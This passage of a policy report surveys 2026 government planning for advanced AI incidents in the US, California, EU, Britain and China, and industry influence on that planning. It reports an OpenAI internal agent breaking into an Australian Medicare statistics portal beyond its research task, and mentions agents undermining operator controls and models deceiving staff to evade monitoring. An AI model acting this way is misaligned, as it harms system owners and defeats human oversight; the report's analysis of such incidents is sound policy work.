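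Meanwhile the Pentagon has focused mainly on building AI, and has put speed first. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a January 2026 strategy to accelerate AI across the military, and Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's memo of that month: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. In June Trump told all national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also required the systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable and controllable", according to Edwards's summary in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026).

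### Federal testing of new models

On 5 May 2026 the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to new models before release, according to EY, the consultancy. Trump then signed an executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a second voluntary process:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
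2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. Officials and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

This process has a trigger and a responsible body, but officials cannot delay a model that worries them. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. The trigger depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not activate it. CAISI's separate agreements may cover some of that gap, since the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* asked CAISI to look at biological, chemical and nuclear risks too.

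The administration finished the framework by early August but kept it confidential, so outsiders cannot judge the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies need not publish the results or even say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted its Astra model. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. Companies that want federal contracts may find the tests hard to refuse, but this pressure gives officials no clear authority in an emergency.

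So far, the decision to hold a model back has rested with its developer. On 28 September OpenAI postponed the release of Astra 6.1 after the model fell short of the company's safety standards in internal tests. The next day six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal monitoring, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to police themselves", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

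On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, in which four senior officials will coordinate federal policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. Their report is therefore due on about 1 February 2027, a day after the Pentagon committee's.

### American plans for AI incidents

The 2025 AI Action Plan briefly covers what to do when AI systems fail. It recommends that NIST help include AI in the standards, methods and equipment of incident-response teams. It also recommends changing the federal playbooks for cyber incidents to require an agency's head of information security to consult its AI officials and CAISI. The plan also proposes a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about threats to AI security.

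NIST began by defining an AI incident. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management* (2026). The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a system or corrupting its training data. The second covers harm caused by an AI system through misuse or malfunction. Existing guidance mostly dealt with attacks. In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about them (CISA, 2025).

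Guidance on malfunctions followed in October 2026, after several companies admitted that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing in which an agent undermines its operator's controls without being instructed to. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

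Rehearsal is the one part of contingency planning that the United States has done and most other governments apparently have not. CISA ran two tabletop exercises, or discussions of an invented emergency, with companies and foreign partners. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, participants worked on a multi-stage cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. The main aims were sharing information and finding gaps in response plans. Such exercises can show whether participants know whom to call, but they do not give participants any new powers.

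The United States still has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the same NIST workshop, distinguishes sharing, a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. The federal measures encourage both, but a company that does neither usually breaks no rule. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add requirements for risk management and outside evaluation.

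### California's route from a veto to a law

California has gone further than the federal government. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions, including being able to shut a model down. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group reported on 17 June 2025.

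*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* put gathering information first. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect employees who report dangers, that outsiders be able to test models, and that the state collect reports of harmful events, as regulators do in aviation and medicine. These measures address the information problem in the Collingridge dilemma. They place a fairly light burden on developers, and the state can use what it learns to decide whether it needs stronger rules.

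Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The expert report led to a law in a little over three months, while the Warnock report took six years. But California's legislators had already debated the vetoed bill, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and the new one.

The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk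 of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

The 15 days begin if a company discovers that one of its models has been deceiving staff to get around their monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The other kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. An agent that breaks into a website without hurting anyone will usually fall outside these definitions.

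The law therefore specifies what triggers a report, the deadline and the responsible office, but it does not let the emergency office order a company to switch a model off. State officials must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature has to pass them. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025, which sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and is due to take effect in 2027.

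### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's 2023 National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious dangers to the country, classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure. Only acute risks, such as a flood or a power failure, come with a worst-case scenario that local services can rehearse. If an AI system caused a sudden disaster, ministers would probably turn to Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make temporary regulations in almost any emergency that threatens serious damage, if existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody knows how well it would work against a fast-moving AI incident.

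The European Union has the strongest legal powers over AI models among the Western governments discussed here. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and most other leading developers signed, sets deadlines for a first report:

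- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the AI Office that a model poses a risk across the Union. The Commission can then investigate, and in serious cases it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. An enabling clause lets it update the technical threshold, set in 2024, that identifies the most capable models. The Commission has not publicly used its power to withdraw a model, and withdrawal would do little about a system running inside a developer's laboratory.

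China includes AI in its general emergency planning. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council revised the National Emergency Response Plan, which now lists AI safety alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and epidemics. The plan grades emergencies at four levels, which determine whether local or central authorities take charge, and it requires drills. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report significant cyber incidents within four hours in many cases, and within one hour for critical infrastructure.

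Chinese regulators also have more control before release, because companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the public. But the emergency plan barely describes what an AI emergency would look like. Officials would know whom to call but might have no agreed way to tell that a dangerous model had appeared.

The table sets the main measures against the parts of a contingency plan.

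| Measure | Trigger | Who acts | Power | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon committee | none | senior defence officials | study and advice only | none known |
| US model testing | classified measure of cyber ability | NSA and the developer | none to delay a release | none known |
| US incident practices | an agent undermines its operator's controls | the developer | none (voluntary) | two CISA exercises on related incidents |
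| California's law | critical safety incident | the developer, then the state | penalties of up to $1 million | none known |
| EU AI Act | serious incident or scientists' alert | the developer, then the Commission | fines, restriction or withdrawal | none known |
| British emergency powers | threat of serious damage | ministers | temporary regulations | none known for AI |
| China's emergency plan | incident graded at four levels | local or central authorities | broad emergency powers | drills required, none known for AI |

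### The Medicare portal breach

A small incident in Australia in 2026 tested the reporting rules in practice. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read files, obtained a list of others and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI and the government said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

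The government called the effects "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but ministers were much angrier about the delay. Documents tabled in parliament, set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), let us divide the delay into three parts. Dates are in Australian time, so some differ by a day from other reports, such as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

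| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach, and Services Australia had not noticed it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told the Australian government |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia had the warning, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety offices did not |

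OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of test and training runs. It said it spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed Services Australia's mailbox for reports of security flaws. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

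A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident could have shortened only the middle period. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, 14 days before OpenAI's email. The European code's five-day deadline for a serious cyber breach would have fallen on 17 August, 24 days before the email, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen 26 days before it.

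However, none of these rules clearly covered the breach. California's definitions mostly require injury or a link to catastrophe, and New York's law was not yet in force. The EU might not have counted the theft of some aggregate statistics as serious, and the breach happened outside its territory. Even a company that fully complied would have reported to an office in California or Brussels, which might not have told the Australian government.

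Reporting rules for the owners of hacked systems would not have helped either. Australia requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and lesser ones within 72, much as China does. But the time limit starts when the operator learns of an incident, and Services Australia did not know about this one until OpenAI told it.

A fairly simple rule would have worked. A developer that finds its agent has entered someone else's system without permission would have to tell the owner and the owner's government within a few days, whether or not anyone was hurt. The first notice could be brief and a fuller report could follow. This two-step process would address OpenAI's point about checking the facts. With a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard by 15 August.

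That would still leave the first 54 days, the longest part of the delay. To shorten it, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents while they worked, and Services Australia would have needed better detection on an old system. US federal tests would not have caught the problem, because they start when a company plans to share a model, and this agent was for internal use. The Australian government alone was responsible for the last nine days, and could have cut them to one or two at almost no cost with a named duty officer and a rule about whom to inform. British emergency planners have had to provide for both since 2005.

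The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review in response to the breach. Information Age reports that the breach has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### The case for holding back

Some officials and economists think governments should wait before making new rules for AI. They argue first that early rules are likely to aim at the wrong thing. Newsom's veto is an example, since he thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. The 2016 White House report followed expert opinion in expecting advanced AI to be decades away, and a detailed law written that year would probably have suited systems very different from the ones that arrived.

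A second argument is that existing agencies already understand the areas where AI will cause trouble. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that specialist regulators should handle most AI regulation, without a new AI super-regulator. A medicines agency, for instance, knows more than an AI office about whether a diagnostic tool is safe. Furman also warned that regulation can protect established companies from competitors. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who studies existential risk at Cambridge, said of the Medicare breach that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones (Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Trump's June order likewise directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed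 with AI.

American officials add that restrictions would help China. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that slowing AI development would amount to "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

In 2023, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT modelled a technology that might cause irreversible damage, where people learn how dangerous it is only over time. In their model, gradual adoption is usually best, even though the technology would raise productivity, because it leaves time to learn about the danger before much of the economy depends on the technology. The result assumes that some of the harm cannot be undone, a point on which many supporters of restraint disagree.

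The Medicare case gives some support to each side. Existing agencies responded competently once they knew about the breach, and it is not obvious that a special AI regulator would have secured the portal any faster. But they could not act until they learned of it. Criminal law is also hard to apply here, because intrusion offences generally depend on intent, and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia's deputy prime minister said only that the breach raised questions about whether anyone had broken the law.

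Holding off on rules about how companies design or train models is therefore much easier to defend than holding off on a duty to report accidents. Reporting does not slow research much, and it gives existing agencies the information they need to act. Voluntary reporting has a poor precedent, since few companies took part in the EPA's voluntary scheme for nanomaterials.

AI also becomes harder to control as it spreads while governments wait, which is the other half of the Collingridge dilemma. Stanley said that about 80,000 people in the Pentagon used AI before the department introduced its own platform, and that up to 2 million now use that platform each week.

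## How investors and advisers shape government planning for AI

President Trump's June 2026 order on testing AI models gives officials up to 30 days of early access to a new model. The version he had planned to sign on 21 May would have given them up to 90. AI companies and a venture capitalist had told the White House that 90 days was too long.

Investors and advisers can influence government plans for AI in six ways. They can speak to a leader in person, sit on an advisory body, or hold a government post while keeping their investments. They can also supply knowledge and staff that a government lacks, pay for research or election campaigns, and keep draft laws ready. Most of these methods are old. Alexander Sachs made the case for fission research to Roosevelt in person, and Herbert Boyer co-founded Genentech while NIH was still writing the rules for gene splicing.

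### Personal access to the president

The May order took weeks to write, with substantial input from the technology industry. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic favoured its voluntary tests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, also seemed to support the order until the night before the signing. The next morning he phoned Trump to object, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, and Trump cancelled the ceremony.

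Sacks argued that companies would feel they had to wait for clearance whatever the order said, and that a future administration could use the system more harshly. Officials replied that the order would not bind a future administration anyway, according to the Washington Post's account, summarised in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*.

It is unclear how much the call mattered. The Post reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also contacted Trump before he decided. Musk called this false, and both he and Meta said the conversations came afterwards. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor reported that the objectors succeeded because they could appeal to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's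 office who wanted faster AI development.

Twelve days later Trump signed an order with few changes of substance apart from a shorter review period, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Companies had reportedly asked for 14 days, so the 30-day period looks like a compromise. Sacks called it a "game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)). Others close to Trump had pushed for the order. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, revived it, and executives at several large AI companies said the White House could not postpone an order indefinitely. If the objectors did change Trump's mind, they briefly delayed the order and made the review much shorter, but did not stop the policy.

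Zuckerberg's role in the White House accord of September 2026 is clearer. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner the week before, where Zuckerberg talked with House Speaker Mike Johnson. He then consulted Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft. Five people confirmed the story to Politico, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta declined to comment. The accord set no penalties or timetable, and its main author runs one of the companies it is supposed to restrain. Zuckerberg described it as a start, and its text allows the commitments to be made law later.

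### Seats on advisory bodies

Sacks now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), as the investor Floyd Kvamme did when it reviewed the nanotechnology programme. Its members include Zuckerberg, Huang and Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence, counted 13 members in July 2026. Its *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) classed 12 of them as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI.

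The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) directs the council to recommend ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology. People who build and sell AI are well qualified to do that, but less obviously suited to advise on when the government should slow AI down.

PCAST comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which applies to most groups of outsiders that the president or a federal agency sets up to give advice. The Act requires:

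- a membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the group's work
- meetings that the public can attend, with advance notice, unless an official closes one for a permitted reason such as secrecy
- public access to minutes and working papers
- a federal official at every meeting.

The balance requirement is the weakest of these rules. The Act does not specify which points of view count, and federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce that requirement.

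The rules on openness have more force, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence discovered. Congress created the commission in 2018. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google who was investing in AI companies, and other members worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The commission met largely in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. In June 2020, more than a year after the commission started work, a federal judge ruled that the Act applied. The commission had to open its meetings, but the ruling did not change its membership. Its final report, in March 2021, called for much higher federal spending on AI, and Congress put several of its proposals into defence laws.

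The Act does not cover groups made up entirely of regular federal officials, so it probably does not apply to Trump's four-member Super Intelligence Force. He has also considered a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If he appoints outsiders to advise him as a group, the group will normally have to follow the Act.

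### David Sacks and the ethics rules

From early 2025 until March 2026, Sacks was a special government employee, a status intended for outside experts who serve temporarily. The status allows up to 130 days of work, paid or unpaid, in any 365-day period, and the employee can keep a private job. Someone who started on inauguration day in 2025 and worked every weekday would have reached the limit in mid-July. That September, Senator Warren's office (2025) sent Sacks a letter asking how many days he had worked.

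Federal criminal law forbids government employees, including temporary ones, to take part in decisions that would affect their own investments. However, the official who appoints an employee can waive this rule after finding that the investments are so small that they are unlikely to affect the employee's work. Sacks received one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, the cryptocurrency waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability". It therefore let him work on rules for the whole industry, but did not cover decisions about a single company in which he had a stake.

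The ethics rules had some effect. Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, according to an ethics-office memo reported by Weiss (2025). He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's company xAI. But he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to NPR's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (Michigan Public, 2025). The waivers described his remaining holdings as "not so substantial" as to influence his work. The public could not check this because his financial disclosure form was not available, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

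Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Sacks replied that selling promising investments to take the job had cost him a lot of money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Trump had dismissed that office's director a month before the March 2025 waiver, so the office's approval is weaker evidence than usual.

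The rules barely applied to Sacks's phone call in May 2026, after he had left his White House post. PCAST has to meet in public when it gives advice as a group, but not when one of its chairs calls the president, so nobody had to announce the call or publish minutes. His change of title also seems to have barely affected his influence. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI, and he told the broadcaster that worry about the technology was "becoming a panic".

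### Knowledge and staff

Officials often depend on AI companies to tell them what the newest models can do. The White House considered the May order after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company limited its release. Anthropic could learn of those abilities before any government did. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI had met members of a House committee to discuss such models. Representative Andrew Garbarino told Axios that these meetings help ensure Congress is "asking the right questions" (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026).

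The companies that attend such meetings can also influence them. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were present when officials presented their confidential framework for testing models. Smaller laboratories, and those that publish their models for anyone to use, fear that rules made this way will protect the largest firms.

Britain brought investors into government. Ian Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI companies, including Anthropic, when he became chair of the government's AI taskforce, later the AI Safety Institute, in June 2023. Despite these investments, he had publicly called two months earlier for companies to slow the race to build advanced AI. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the investment firm Entrepreneur First, wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which was mainly about growth. The government agreed to take forward all 50 of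 his recommendations.

People also move from government to companies. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic had hired several former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the American AI safety institute. A government that loses its few specialists this way may later need the company's help to understand the company's products. But such hires do not always bring influence. Trump's officials complained about them and came to see Anthropic as an obstacle.

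Legislators can also turn to experts outside the companies. According to IAPP, Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a closed session that was due to include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate an AI hacking incident. Another expected speaker was Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. Such experts may have strong policy views even if they have no AI product to sell. They usually learn about an unreleased model later than its developer does.

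### Money for elections and research

Leading the Future was the largest known campaign fund devoted to AI in early 2026. It is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections but cannot give money to candidates. According to Axios, it had raised more than $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others in the industry. Its backers want to encourage innovation and avoid different AI rules in each state. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI rules.

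Such a fund can influence legislators without spending anything in their districts. A member of Congress who sees it attack a colleague over an AI bill may decide not to sponsor another. This influence is hard to detect because there is no payment or vote to study.

Donors also pay for research on how governments should prepare. RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran 26 exercises between June 2025 and February 2026 in which players responded to imagined crises involving advanced AI. RAND says it paid for them with operating income and with gifts made or recommended by DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving. It also says that it started the project independently and that donors have no influence over its findings.

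Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Coefficient Giving advises it on grants. Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. This does not show that RAND's work is wrong, and RAND makes it easy to check who paid for it. But a donor can affect what governments prepare for without changing any findings, by paying for research on one danger and not another. If donors interested in advanced AI pay for most studies of future emergencies, officials will have more detailed advice on losing control of an AI system than on, for example, a wave of AI-assisted fraud.

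### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. Anthropic had been publicly campaigning for some of the draft's ideas since June, when it proposed its Advanced AI Framework. It also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

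Under the draft, developers of the most powerful models would have to test them, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. The process for stopping a model has four steps, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and other outlets describe it:

1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department examine the developer and its models. The developer may pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the result.
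2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists must report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. If the department agrees that the risk is imminent, it can ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

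The department can ask for a suspension only if the risk involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Suppose an evaluator finds that criminals are about to use a model to shut down hospital computers across a region. The department could ask for a suspension if the evaluator expected $1.2 billion in damage, but not if the evaluator expected $600 million in damage and 30 serious injuries. It also could not ask for one if criminals were using the model for fraud that cost $5 billion, because fraud is not one of those three sources.

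California's law uses almost the same figures to define a catastrophe, but mainly to decide what companies must assess and report. Anthropic's draft gives the figures a much stronger role by using them to limit when the government can intervene. The draft was also more cautious than Anthropic's earlier proposals. The table compares the draft with the June framework, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes it, and with the company's statement on state laws that month.

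| | June 2026 | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could act | "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | foreseeable and imminent risk above the set figures |
| Who could block a model | governments | a judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | states keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law | federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |

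An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the June proposals and called them "sensible policies". In a statement to Reuters, carried in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the company emphasised that the government would be able to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Anthropic later called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

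Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with going further than its competitors. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, because it gave regulators much less power to write rules or shut down a model in an emergency. The draft did improve on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors continuing contracts and better access to information. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi accused the company of putting its business interests and political risks ahead of safety.

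Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock thought even someone who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. The clause could therefore protect the company and guard against political abuse.

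Whether the draft would hurt or benefit Anthropic depends on what Congress would otherwise pass. It would add several duties to those in existing federal law, but it would give the government less power than the FRONTIER Act. It also has more parts of a contingency plan than current federal measures do, including a trigger, a responsible body and a legal power to stop a model.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing another bill. In September, sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) said it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. By late October, disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).

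### Planning for the politics after a catastrophe

A week before Politico published Anthropic's draft, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a political revolt after an AI disaster. The report, which Ya Libnan republished as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), describes the most likely event as a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

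The executives believed that Congress would not pass AI regulation then, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after the first catastrophe. They were deliberately planning to use what Kingdon calls a policy window, and they focused mainly on educating members of Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Axios did not connect its findings to the Anthropic draft, and Anthropic was openly seeking a law before any disaster.

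Critics of the industry prepare in the same way. A writer in The Progressive (2026) wants "prepared legislation on the shelf" that would let the government shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. Academics have also written financial reforms for Congress to use if the AI investment boom collapses. Their *After the AI Crash* (2026) warns that legislators rushing to respond to a crash tend to drop broad reforms that take time to work out.

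Drafting laws in advance is useful because a law written in the week after a disaster is likely to be worse than one people have had a year to criticise. But large companies have an advantage, since they can pay lawyers to keep a draft up to date and lobbyists to explain it to every relevant office. When a chance to pass a law comes, busy legislators may choose the draft they already know. Outsiders could examine Anthropic's bill before then only because someone leaked it.

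### Telling influence from agreement

Developers and investors often know the technology best and may be the first to see a danger. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes companies bringing rival plans for superintelligence to Washington, some based on spreading powerful AI widely and others on containing it. Officials who hear both can compare them. But a company gains when a government plans for a future that suits its products, and neither side is likely to suggest a future without such products.

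Financial interests do not always predict advice in a simple way. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would see this as an attempt to lock in the company's lead. Yet the accompanying framework exempted developers that earned less than $500 million from AI and spent less than $1 billion on AI research, so it would mostly have burdened Anthropic and its largest rivals. Sacks continued to argue for light regulation after selling his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, so those stakes were probably not his reason, though he still had hundreds of other investments.

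A leader may also choose advisers because they already agree with him. Evidence of what the leader wanted beforehand helps show whether an adviser changed a decision. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is a fairly good example of an adviser's influence. According to NPR, the White House shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it, so the eventual order did not simply reflect a view they already shared. But OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for months, so Sacks may not have been the deciding influence.

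Dated drafts can also help identify influence. The change from 90 days to 30 followed specific complaints from companies, while most of the order stayed the same, which suggests that the companies influenced that figure. Phone records could establish whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before or after he cancelled the signing, but not what he would have done if nobody had called.

A list of successful requests makes any lobbyist look powerful, so the requests a government refuses are also informative. In their March 2025 submissions on the government's AI plan, Google asked for a federal override of state AI laws, while Anthropic asked for tighter limits on chip exports, including Nvidia's H20 chip (Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*). Trump later acted against state AI laws and agreed to allow sales of some advanced chips to China. Google got much of what it wanted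 and Anthropic did not, but the administration favoured less regulation and more American exports anyway. The evidence of influence would be stronger if a request went against the president's known views and succeeded after the adviser gained access to him, when similar requests from people without access had failed.

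## Plans proposed for advanced AI, and how far the older cases support them

Governments have prepared so little for advanced AI that researchers outside government have written their own plans. Several came out in 2026, ranging from hiring more experts to a treaty under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Planning by capability

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that this approach works poorly for AI because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. Britain's official assessment also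 leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

Capability-based planning, which defence and disaster agencies already use, does not bet on one scenario. Planners list what the state must be able to do across many emergencies, then look for what it cannot yet do. Mengesha and colleagues adapt the method to AI in five steps:

1. Collect scenarios. They chose four classes of danger: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they set three either-or questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit the eight possible combinations of answers.
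2. List capabilities. Each one pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Their list has 65.
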